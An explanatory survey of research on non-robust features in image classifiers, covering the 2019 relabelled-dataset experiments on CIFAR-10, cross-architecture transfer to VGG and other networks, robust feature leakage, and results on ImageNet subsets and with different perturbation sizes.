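# Whether non-robust features are useful across architectures and learning paradigms

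## What was found in 2019, and what would make it a general result?

Non-robust features are patterns in data that help a machine-learning model predict the right label, but that a very small change to the input can alter so that they lead the model to a wrong one. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "ship". Researchers have known since about 2013 that someone can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a confident wrong answer by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice. They call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

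Many early explanations treated adversarial examples as a defect of the network, caused for instance by overfitting to a limited training set or by the enormous number of dimensions in which images vary. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that classifiers go wrong because they rely on patterns that do predict the label but that people don't see. Their main evidence was an experiment in which they perturbed thousands of pictures, gave them labels that look wrong to a human, and trained a new network on nothing else. The network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. Researchers have since debated how far that finding extends to other kinds of network, other collections of pictures, and other ways of learning.

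### Making a perturbation

A classifier turns an image $x$, a list of pixel values, into a score for each class. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, which is large when the scores disagree with the correct label. An attack uses the same loss function but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a target class $t$ and computes the gradient of the loss for $t$ with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that would most quickly push the network towards predicting $t$. The attacker changes the picture by a small step in that direction. If the picture is now further than a set limit $\varepsilon$ from the original, the attacker moves it to the nearest picture within the limit (the "projection"). The attacker then recomputes the gradient and takes another step.

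Ilyas and colleagues ran 100 such steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They set $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in the $L_2$ norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, 3,072 numbers in all. A perturbation that spent its whole allowance evenly would therefore move each number by about 0.009, a little over two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. (Other studies limit the largest change to any single value instead, the $L_\infty$ norm, often to 4/255 or 8/255.)

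### What counts as a non-robust feature

The 2019 definitions cover the simplest case, two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that over the whole data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ it has mean zero and variance one. "How furry is this?" could be a feature, and so could a faint texture that nobody has a word for. A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with $y$, meaning that the product of the two averages at least $\rho$ over $\mathcal{D}$:

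$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[y\cdot f(x)] \ge \rho.$$

It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ in a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero, and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

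A linear feature illustrates the difference. Suppose $f$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights $w$. The most damaging perturbation of $L_2$ length $\varepsilon$ points in the direction $-yw$ and lowers $y\cdot f(x)$ by exactly $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ for every picture. A feature with usefulness 0.8 and $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 = 0.1$ keeps a worst-case correlation of 0.7. A feature with usefulness 0.3 and $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 = 1$ drops to −0.7, so under attack it is stronger evidence for the wrong class than it was for the right one. Ordinary training doesn't discourage the network from using the second feature, because the feature helps on clean pictures. Adversarial training does, because it perturbs each training picture as harmfully as the limit allows before the network learns from it.

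The formal definition of a non-robust feature covers more than the intuition behind it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous, arguing that every distribution has non-robust features under it and that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the real data. Ilyas and colleagues grant that a feature could qualify by adding a non-robust, useless pattern to a robust, useful one, which is not what people usually mean by the term. They answer that their experiments rule out such combinations, since a student network could not have learned from them. Their case for useful non-robust features therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

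### One dog, three training sets

Ilyas and colleagues built three altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. For each version, they started with a source network, a ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer design) trained in the ordinary way, and ended by training a student network only on the altered pictures and testing it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. The steps in between differed, as the example of one dog photograph illustrates.

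For the *random-target relabelled dataset* ($\mathcal{D}_{rand}$ in the paper), the procedure draws one of the ten classes at random, say "ship". PGD then looks for the nearby picture that the source network most confidently takes for a ship:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t),$$

where $L_C$ is the source network's loss and $t$ is "ship". The altered picture still looks like a dog, and it goes into the new training set with the label "ship". The next dog might become a truck, or about one time in ten stay a dog. Because the draw ignores what the picture shows, visible dogs turn up equally often under every label and so predict nothing. The thing that "ship" pictures have in common is whatever PGD put into them.

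The *shifted-target relabelled dataset* ($\mathcal{D}_{det}$) replaces the random draw with a fixed rule that makes the target the next class in the list. CIFAR-10 lists its classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, so every dog is relabelled "frog" and every truck is relabelled "airplane". PGD works as before. The visible content of the pictures now predicts their labels perfectly, but the rule it teaches (if it looks like a dog, answer "frog") gives the wrong answer on every ordinary photograph.

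The *feature-matched non-robust dataset* ($\mathcal{D}_{NR}$) needs a second photograph instead of a target class. Just before its final layer, the source network has reduced a picture to a list of numbers, $g(x)$, from which that last layer computes the class scores. The procedure takes a training picture $x$, perhaps of a truck, records $g(x)$, and then adjusts the dog picture until the source network represents it in nearly the same way:

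$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r) - g(x)\rVert_2, \quad\text{starting from the dog.}$$

After 1,000 small steps, the picture still looks more like the dog than the truck, and it goes into the training set labeled "truck". Ilyas and colleagues made this set as a control for another experiment. In that experiment, they ran the same matching with an adversarially trained source network and got pictures that do resemble their labels. Their pseudocode for the matching keeps pixel values valid but doesn't cap the total change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, added a cap of 0.5 in $L_2$ when they rebuilt the non-robust version.

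The literature uses similar names for three different datasets. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature-matched set the "non-robust dataset" in their main text, but their pseudocode uses the symbol $\mathcal{D}_{NR}$ for the two relabelled sets. Nakkiran's "non-robust experiment" uses the shifted-target set, while Li and colleagues mean the feature-matched set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "nonrobust feature dataset" for a set built from random targets. The three sets give very different accuracies even when the source network, student design and underlying photographs are the same, so two papers that report different numbers for "the non-robust dataset" may only have built different datasets.

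### The original results

The table compares the accuracies from the 2019 paper with those from a reproduction in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), which also used ResNet-50 networks. Guessing among ten classes would score 10%.

| Student's training set | Label on the dog picture | What the visible dog suggests about the label | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
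|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | dog | the right answer | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Feature-matched | truck (from a second photograph) | nothing | 87.68% | 81.5% |
| Random-target | ship (drawn at random) | nothing | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Shifted-target | frog (always) | a consistently wrong answer | 43.7% | 33.4% |

The student network did much better than guessing on ordinary photographs. If the perturbations in its training data had exploited only quirks of one particular source network, the student would have learned to recognise those quirks, which would not have helped it classify ordinary photographs. So at least some of what PGD adds to a picture of a dog to make the source network label it "ship" must also be present in real pictures of ships. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the features derive from patterns in the data distribution itself.

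The result was easy to reproduce, but the size of the effect varied. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), an overview of six invited comments on the paper, reports that two of the commenters independently re-implemented the relabelled-set experiments. Both were sceptical at first but found the effect. Crawford and colleagues came within about a point of the original result on random targets but were ten points below it on shifted targets.

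The feature-matched set scores highest, but it is probably not the best evidence. Matching copies the source network's whole internal representation of a real truck, rather than only pushing the image towards the class "truck". An ordinary network's representation mixes robust and non-robust features, so the matched image may carry some of both, and nothing in the construction penalises a student network for using the robust ones. The starting point also matters a good deal. When Ilyas and colleagues started the matching from random noise instead of a photograph, the student's accuracy fell to 45.6%, which they thought might be because the resulting images look so little like natural ones.

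### Why shifted targets make the stricter test

When target labels are chosen at random, the perturbation could still leak a little visible content, which the student could learn from without any hidden patterns. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a toy feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because a perturbation can move it by only 0.1. If the pictures are relabelled at random, half of those labelled "cat" are cats, which the attack has nudged up to 1.1, and half are dogs, which it has nudged up to −0.9. Their average is 0.1, and the average for pictures labelled "dog" is −0.1. Random relabelling had made the feature uninformative, but the attack gives it a weak correlation with the new labels in the correct direction, and a student can learn from that.

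With shifted targets, the same nudge is too small to reverse the feature's sign. Every picture labelled "cat" is a dog with a feature value of −0.9, and every picture labelled "dog" is a cat with a value of 0.9. A model that learns to use this feature will therefore classify clean cats as dogs.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak by training a linear model on only ten features. These were linear features taken from a robust linear classifier, and their robustness can be verified by calculation. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test pictures when trained on the random-target set, and 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on the shifted-target set. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since a deep network might find subtler robust traces than a linear model can. A fair part of the student's 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore have nothing to do with non-robust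 features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88% instead of 63.3%.) For shifted targets, Goh found no leak and thought it plausible that non-robust features drive most of the accuracy.

Unlike the other two sets, the shifted-target set makes it possible to check whether the student learned from visible content or from the perturbations, because the two rules give different labels for every clean photograph. A student that learned from visible content will label an ordinary dog "frog", while one that learned from the perturbations will label it "dog". When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same student against both labels, it predicted the true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class 16.2% of the time. When they rebuilt the training set with an adversarially trained source network, whose predictions are hard to change with small perturbations, the pattern reversed, with 5.8% for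 the true class and 65.5% for the shifted one. This would be expected if the perturbations from a robust source contained little for the student to learn and it learned from the visible content instead.

The 5.8% is also a better baseline than 10% for this test, because a student that ignores the perturbations should be misled by the visible content and score below chance. Even modest accuracy is therefore evidence that a student learned from the perturbations, though it does not show that students always prefer them to the visible content. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a smaller ResNet-18 and larger perturbations. With an $L_2$ limit of 2.5, the student chose the true class slightly more often than the shifted one, 33.2% against 27.3%. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, it chose the true class in 23.7% of cases and the shifted class in 40.4%. The student learned non-robust features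 in both versions, but in the second it relied more on the misleading visible content.

### Learning with labels and without

In all of these experiments, the student learned from labels. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from pictures alone by solving a task constructed from them. Li and colleagues compared three common forms of self-supervised learning with supervised learning.

In supervised learning, a network trains on labeled pictures, usually with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to a picture's label. Anything in the picture that raises this probability lowers the loss, whether or not a person could see it.

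Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that outputs a list of numbers describing a picture instead of a class label. SimCLR, a well-known version, makes two random variants of each photograph by cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours. It trains the encoder to produce similar numbers for the two variants and dissimilar numbers for variants of different photographs. Training therefore favours features that survive the cropping and recolouring and also distinguish one photograph from another.

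Masked-image learning trains a network to fill in hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones. The masked autoencoder (MAE) is the standard example. To fill in a hidden ear, the network has to make some use of the rest of the head.

Training a diffusion model adds random Gaussian noise to a photograph, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and the network learns to estimate what was added. These models are best known for generating images, which they do by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Their inner layers also hold a description of the image, which researchers can read out. Li and colleagues used a DDPM-type model and took their description from one of its upsampling layers.

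None of the three self-supervised methods produces a classifier, so researchers usually use a linear probe to compare them with a method that does. They freeze the encoder, pass labelled pictures through it, and train a single linear layer to predict the labels from the encoder's output. The probe's accuracy on test pictures measures how much information about the class weighted sums of that output can recover. A low score can mean that the encoder discarded the information or kept it in a form that weighted sums cannot recover.

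### Three different kinds of generality

The 2019 result on CIFAR-10 covers one network architecture, one dataset of small photographs and one training objective. The claim that non-robust features are useful could extend to other architectures, datasets or objectives, but evidence for one of these extensions does not establish the others.

The claim about architecture is that a network can learn from perturbations made with a network of a different design. If it could not, the patterns might reflect peculiarities of ResNets more than anything in the images. To test the claim, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbations from a single ResNet-50. They did not claim that every network must learn the patterns, and in their later responses Engstrom and colleagues acknowledged that some useful features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

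The result generalizes across datasets if the whole procedure works again on different photographs, with a new source network and a new student. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so a classifier might rely on faint texture there only because little else is available. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure on a nine-class subset of ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger.

The claim that non-robust features are useful across training objectives is harder to meet than the claims about architectures and datasets. A model with a new architecture or dataset still trains on labels, which reward it for using patterns that barely change the image. Contrastive, masked and diffusion models get no such reward. They train on the altered dog image without its "ship" label, which is used only afterwards to train a probe. Li and colleagues argued that a feature should be called truly useful only if it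 is also useful under these objectives, and they reported that non-robust features taken from supervised networks mostly are not.

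## Can a network of a different architecture learn from the same perturbations?

Convolutional networks with different architectures can learn from the same perturbations, although some learn much more than others. For vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and plain fully connected networks, the available evidence is only indirect.

A direct test trains a student of one architecture on perturbations made with a source network of another, then scores the student on ordinary photographs. An indirect test takes two networks trained on ordinary photographs and checks whether adversarial examples made for one also fool the other, or whether the two represent pictures in similar ways. The indirect test measures what a network learned when it had whole photographs to learn from, so a network could do badly on it and still do well on the direct test, which measures what an architecture can learn from the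 perturbations alone.

### Five students of one ResNet-50

Ilyas and colleagues tested this directly on CIFAR-10. They built the shifted-target set with an ordinary ResNet-50, then trained VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and a new ResNet-50 on it. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers. The two ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, DenseNet feeds each layer's output to many later layers, and Inception-v3 runs filters of several sizes side by side.

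For each architecture, they also measured the share of the ResNet-50's adversarial examples that fooled a standard classifier, called the transfer rate. Each architecture is one point on a graph, with the student's accuracy on clean photographs on the horizontal axis and the transfer rate on the vertical axis.

The paper shows these results in a graph without a table of values. All five students fall between roughly 25% and 50% accuracy, with transfer rates between roughly 60% and 100%. VGG-16 has the lowest accuracy, some way behind the rest, but it still scored well above chance and even further above the 5.8% baseline for this test. All five architectures therefore learned something from the ResNet-50's perturbations that helps to classify real photographs.

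The architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Ilyas and colleagues had predicted this. If adversarial examples work by altering non-robust features, they should transfer best to networks that use the same features as the source network, and those should be the architectures that learn those features most easily.

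A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, where the paper appeared, asked what "transfer success rate" meant. A second graph in the appendix partly answers this. It repeats the comparison with targeted attacks, as Nakkiran had suggested, and counts a transfer only if the second network gives the particular class that the attacker chose. The caption contrasts this with "just misclassification", which implies that the first graph counted any wrong answer. The second graph's vertical axis runs from 0 to 80%, so targeted attacks transferred less often, but the upward slope remained.

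The targeted version is better evidence for shared features. A perturbation could cause a wrong answer just by degrading the image, but to make a second network output "ship", it almost has to contain a feature that both networks associate with ships.

### How much five points can show

All five students score well above the baseline, which is enough to show that other architectures can learn from the perturbations, whatever the slope. The evidence that learnability tracks transfer is much weaker. It comes from only five points, so a linear correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual 5% significance level. If accuracy and transfer were unrelated, their rankings would still have a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly.

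Almost any theory would predict that the ResNet-50 student, one of the five points, scores high on both axes, because it has the same architecture as the source. Without it, four points remain, and two rankings of four items match perfectly by chance one time in 24. VGG-16 is so far from the other points that it strongly affects the position of any fitted line.

The horizontal positions are uncertain too. Three groups have trained ResNet-50 students on shifted-target versions of CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues got 43.7%, Crawford and colleagues 33.4%, and Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, 21.9%. The last group shuffled the class labels by a fixed permutation, which may not have been the shift to the next class, and its perturbations may have differed in size. Still, the results for this one architecture span 22 points, nearly the width of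 the whole graph. The 2019 paper lists its training settings by dataset, not by architecture, so VGG-16 may simply have trained under settings that suited a ResNet.

Another experiment gives the trend some support. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer between networks, and found that a student could not learn a good classifier from them. When Engstrom and colleagues added that dataset to the graph, its point fell on the trendline. This point comes from varying the perturbations, not the architecture, so it provides little evidence about VGG or DenseNet. But it does make it more plausible that transfer and learnability have a common cause.

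### Why VGG-16 lags behind

*Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019), one of the invited comments on the 2019 paper, discusses the outlier, VGG-16. It points out that the perturbations can contain only the non-robust features that the ResNet-50 had learned. On this reading, the graph measures how well each architecture captures the ResNet-50's non-robust features. VGG-16 might rely just as heavily on non-robust features that a ResNet never learned.

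The 2019 graph has only one source network, so it can't show whether VGG scored low because its design differs from the source's or because it is worse at learning non-robust features of any kind. Using VGG as the source would distinguish the two explanations. VGG students would do much better on those perturbations if the mismatch were the cause, and would still lag otherwise.

Nakano explored the second possibility through a puzzle about neural style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the style of another by adjusting its pixels until a classifier's internal activations match. VGG networks were known to do this well and most other designs badly. Nakano suggested that VGG's results may look right to people because VGG picks up fewer features that people can't see. Replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one drastically improved the pictures. This shows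 that robust features help with style transfer, but not that VGG has more of them. Nakano acknowledged this, noting that in published tests VGG was only slightly more robust than ResNets and less robust than the older AlexNet, which was not known to work well for style transfer.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that AlexNet does work if the method uses its early layers, and that the robustness of individual layers might matter more than the robustness of the final prediction. They measured it for a layer $f$ as

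$$R(f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'}\lVert f(x')-f(x_1)\rVert_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert_2\big]},$$

where $x'$ ranges over small perturbations of $x_1$. The numerator is how far an attacker can move the layer's output, and the denominator is how far apart the outputs for two different pictures usually are, so a low value means a robust layer. In networks trained on ImageNet, the first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The later layers were not.

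This could help explain the lag if VGG's early layers tend to damp small changes before the rest of the network can use them. However, nobody in the exchange tested that on the CIFAR-10 students, and a student trained from scratch on perturbed pictures might well develop more sensitive early layers.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) lends some weight to the simpler idea of a mismatch. It takes pictures that one network represents alike and measures how similarly a second network represents them. Its experiments on CIFAR-10 compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19, using the layer just before the classifier. ResNets scored high with one another after ordinary training, and networks of different architectures converged on high scores after adversarial training. If ordinarily trained VGGs and ResNets ignore different things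 in a picture, that could explain why a VGG learns less from a ResNet's perturbations than another ResNet does.

### Could the student be copying the source's weights?

Changing the architecture also helps to rule out an uninteresting explanation of the whole 2019 result. The source network helped to make every picture in the student's training set, so those pictures might somehow encode the source's weights, and the student might just copy the source without learning anything about photographs.

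The weights of a ResNet-50 can't be copied into a VGG-16, because the layers differ in number, shape and connection. Engstrom and colleagues therefore argued that copying in "weight space" cannot explain why students succeed across architectures. Ilyas and colleagues had already trained students with different architectures from the source model on the feature-matched non-robust set and its robust counterpart. They report the same results, but do not give these students' accuracies or name their architectures.

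The argument is effective against the claim that the student literally copies the source's weights. But the student could still imitate what the source computes, which networks of quite different designs can do. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description, which they call feature distillation, and consider it the same as their own hypothesis, because imitating the source's features would help on new photographs only if those features were already good for classifying them.

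### Do different networks settle on the same features anyway?

A VGG can learn a ResNet's features, but it might not learn them from ordinary photographs. Springer and colleagues gave a reason to expect only partial overlap between the features that different networks learn. A large visible pattern, such as a dog's head, contains many small ones, such as the texture of the nose. Any of these might predict "dog" well enough and still be easy to alter with a slight perturbation. Two networks could learn different ones and reach the same accuracy.

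To test whether non-robust features are tied to visible patterns in this way, they trained ResNet-50 students on random-target and shifted-target sets and tested them on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt by feature matching. The matching networks varied in robustness. If the matching network is adversarially trained, only robust features should predict the label in the rebuilt pictures. The table gives accuracies in per cent, where chance is 10%. Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of perturbation that the matching network was trained to resist.

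| ResNet-50 classifier, by training set | Ordinary test pictures | Rebuilt, $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=1/16$ | $\varepsilon=1/4$ | $\varepsilon=1/2$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 58.3 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| Random-target | 46.8 | 38.8 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Shifted-target | 21.9 | 31.8 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |

The random-target student beat chance on every rebuilt set, but robust feature leakage could explain part of that. The shifted-target student, which controls for leakage, also beat chance, by a thin margin on CIFAR-10 and a wider one on a nine-class subset of ImageNet. On that subset, a ResNet-20 student scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on the sets rebuilt with robust networks, against a chance level of 11.1%. Some non-robust features therefore seem to respond to small parts of patterns that people can see.

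In the top row, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 58.3% on pictures matched to another ordinary ResNet-50 and 79.9% on pictures matched to a slightly robust one. Springer and colleagues concluded that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones. Judging by these scores, even two networks of the same design share only some of their non-robust features when their starting weights differ.

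Pictures matched to an ordinary network keep more of the misleading look of their starting picture, which may explain part of the rise from 58.3% to 79.9%.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) took the idea across architectures in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*. They found that adversarially trained convolutional networks on ImageNet represent pictures in very similar ways whatever their design, and that ordinary networks do not. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retested this with more datasets and more measures of similarity. The main measure in the earlier work was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). It takes two tables of activations, $R$ and $R'$, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron, centres the columns, and computes

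$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\lVert R'^{\top}R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top}R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^{\top}R'\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 when the two representations match up to rotation and scale, and 0 when no neuron in one correlates with any neuron in the other.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, similarity between networks rose with robustness on all four measures that Klabunde and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four showed a significant trend. Highly robust networks also agreed with each other less often about the class of an ordinary photograph than ordinary networks did. Much of that disagreement seems to arise in the final layer, because new linear classifiers trained on the robust ImageNet representations agreed more.

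Their results on feature-matched pictures are more relevant here. When an ordinary network does the matching, the output is essentially the feature-matched non-robust set, and the researchers could check whether a network with a different architecture represents the altered picture as the first one does. This similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. Ordinary networks therefore respond to less similar features than robust networks do.

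These findings are compatible with the five students' success. The similarity studies examine networks trained on whole photographs, which contain many predictive patterns. A student trained on a ResNet-50's perturbations has little else to learn that would help it on the test, so it can learn features it would otherwise have missed.

### Transformers, Mixers and fully connected networks

All five architectures in the 2019 experiment are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. This makes local texture easy to detect, and a faint local texture could plausibly be a non-robust feature. So the experiment can't rule out that the student networks succeeded because they share this way of processing pictures.

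Training networks with other architectures on the same perturbations would test this. A vision transformer (ViT) splits the image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. An MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with ordinary fully connected layers. A plain fully connected network takes the pixels as one long list, with no built-in information about which are neighbours.

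The limited evidence on transformers comes from attack transfer. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) noted that earlier transfer studies had covered convolutional networks, with no known large-scale study of transfer between those and transformers. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) showed that attacks transfer substantially better when the source network has had a little adversarial training, even between convolutional networks and transformers. The two families must therefore respond to some of the same small changes. But the improvement came from making the source slightly robust, so it is weaker evidence about the features of an ordinary source like the one in the 2019 experiment.

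*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures, including ResNets and ViTs, by how well adversarial attacks transfer between them. Changing the architecture altered the similarity score more than changing the starting weights or the training settings did. If networks that are more vulnerable to transferred attacks also learn more from the perturbations, as the five-point graph suggests, a transformer should learn less from a ResNet's perturbations than another ResNet would. This prediction is shaky because it extends a trend among five convolutional networks to a different family.

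None of these studies trained a transformer, a Mixer or a fully connected network on perturbed, relabelled images with ordinary supervised learning, though other studies may have. Goh trained a linear model, which is not convolutional, but restricted it to robust features to measure leakage, so it could not have learned the non-robust ones.

The missing experiment also matters for the self-supervised results. Masked autoencoders are usually built on vision transformers, so when one learns little from perturbations made with a convolutional network, the cause might be the training objective or the architecture. Training a supervised transformer on the same images would help show which.

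## Does the result hold on other datasets, at other scales and with other attacks?

Models have learned from perturbed, relabelled images in several other datasets, including handwritten digits and photographs with about fifty times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's. Their accuracy ranges from above 90% to below 1%, depending heavily on how the researchers made the perturbations and chose the labels. Most of these tests used ten classes or fewer, so they provide little evidence about harder classification problems.

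### Larger photographs, but few classes

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Ilyas and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 of those classes into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They made the perturbations with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an $L_2$ limit of 3. For photographs of the usual size, 224 × 224 pixels, this limit allows an average change of about 0.008 to each colour value, nearly the same as on CIFAR-10.

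The student scored 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with shifted targets, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training. Both results are more than 20 points higher than on CIFAR-10, so the effect does not depend on small images.

The 64.4% is harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are dog breeds. If the test pictures keep that proportion, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score 58%. The student could not have learned to do this from the label counts, since the shift gave every dog picture a label other than "dog". But it could have reached 64.4% by recognising dogs well and the other animals badly.

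Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, avoided this problem by using ImageNet-M10, which has ten classes, each made by merging six ImageNet classes. With random targets and an $L_2$ limit of 3, their ResNet-18 student scored 76.6%, compared with 10% for guessing.

We can't infer much about all 1,000 classes from either collection. A perturbation can make a picture pass for a dog by using any feature that 118 breeds share, and the student only has to distinguish dogs from groups such as fish and insects. With the original classes, the perturbation would need a feature typical of one terrier but not of a closely related one. The student would also have only about 1,300 pictures per label, instead of roughly 29,000.

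Park and colleagues left out full ImageNet because building the training sets would have taken too much computation. That is a good reason for the more elaborate perturbations they studied, but a weaker one for ordinary perturbations. One PGD step takes about as much computation as one training step on the same picture, and they used ten steps per picture. Perturbing all of ImageNet this way would take about as much computation as ten passes through the training set, and researchers commonly train an ImageNet classifier for around ninety passes.

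### Fresh test pictures and no proper validation set

Other researchers collected CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, to check whether classifiers had overfit the original CIFAR-10 test set. Ilyas and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 students on it. The random-target student scored 55%, down from 63.3% on the original test set, and the shifted-target student scored 44%, about the same as on the original. Both did better than the usual relationship between scores on the two test sets would predict.

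This check is more important here than in ordinary training. Researchers usually choose settings such as the learning rate by testing on a validation set, which is data they hold back from training. In these experiments, the validation pictures have altered labels too. On the shifted-target set, a student that ignores the perturbations and calls every dog a frog would score very well on the validation set but fail on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore had no sound way to decide when to stop training, so they reported accuracy at the last step instead of the best one.

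Park and colleagues tried a grid of settings and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. This is a reasonable way to test whether a student can learn anything from the perturbations, but it gives the best result rather than a typical one. They also found that students overfit without data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and recolouring of training pictures), whereas the settings Ilyas and colleagues chose by grid search left it out for three of the four relabelled sets. Accuracy differences of several points between studies may therefore reflect training choices more than the features.

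### How large the perturbation should be

Nakkiran's shifted-target experiments allowed much larger perturbations than the original 2019 experiments. The $L_2$ limit of 2.5 was five times the original 0.5, and the $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 permits an $L_2$ length of up to 1.74. The students' accuracies of 33.2% and 23.7% were still below the original 43.7%. But Nakkiran also used a smaller network and ten PGD steps instead of 100, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of perturbation size.

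Park and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by raising the $L_2$ limit on ImageNet-M10 from 3 to 6. Accuracy fell slightly, from 76.6% to 74.5%. Once the perturbations are large enough, making them larger seems to add little.

The type of limit on the perturbations has no consistent effect either. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, trained WideResNets, a wider variant of ResNet, on shifted-target versions of CIFAR-10. Their students did better with $L_\infty$ perturbations (51.5%) than with $L_2$ perturbations (42.8%), the reverse of Nakkiran's result.

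Perturbations can also be too small to teach a student much. Crawford and colleagues measured this in January 2026 by checking whether a perturbation that fools one network also changes the predictions of others. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and averaged their outputs, written $\tilde f$. They then scored each pair of original and perturbed pictures as

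$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\Vert\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y,t}},$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The denominator $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between clean pictures of the original class $y$ and the target class $t$. A score near 1 means that the four copies see the change as comparable to swapping a real dog for a real ship. A score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a weakness of the attacked network alone, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

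The table gives the share of successful attacks on ordinary networks that scored below 0.10. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| $L_\infty$ limit | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | SVHN, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 34.7% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 21.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| 16/255 | – | 1.2% |

Many small attacks therefore succeed without altering any feature that the other copies use. Crawford and colleagues estimated that the smallest change that does alter such shared features averages 0.38 in $L_2$ on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The 2019 limit of 0.5 is only a little above that average, so a sizeable minority of the images in the original experiment may have contained little for a student to learn.

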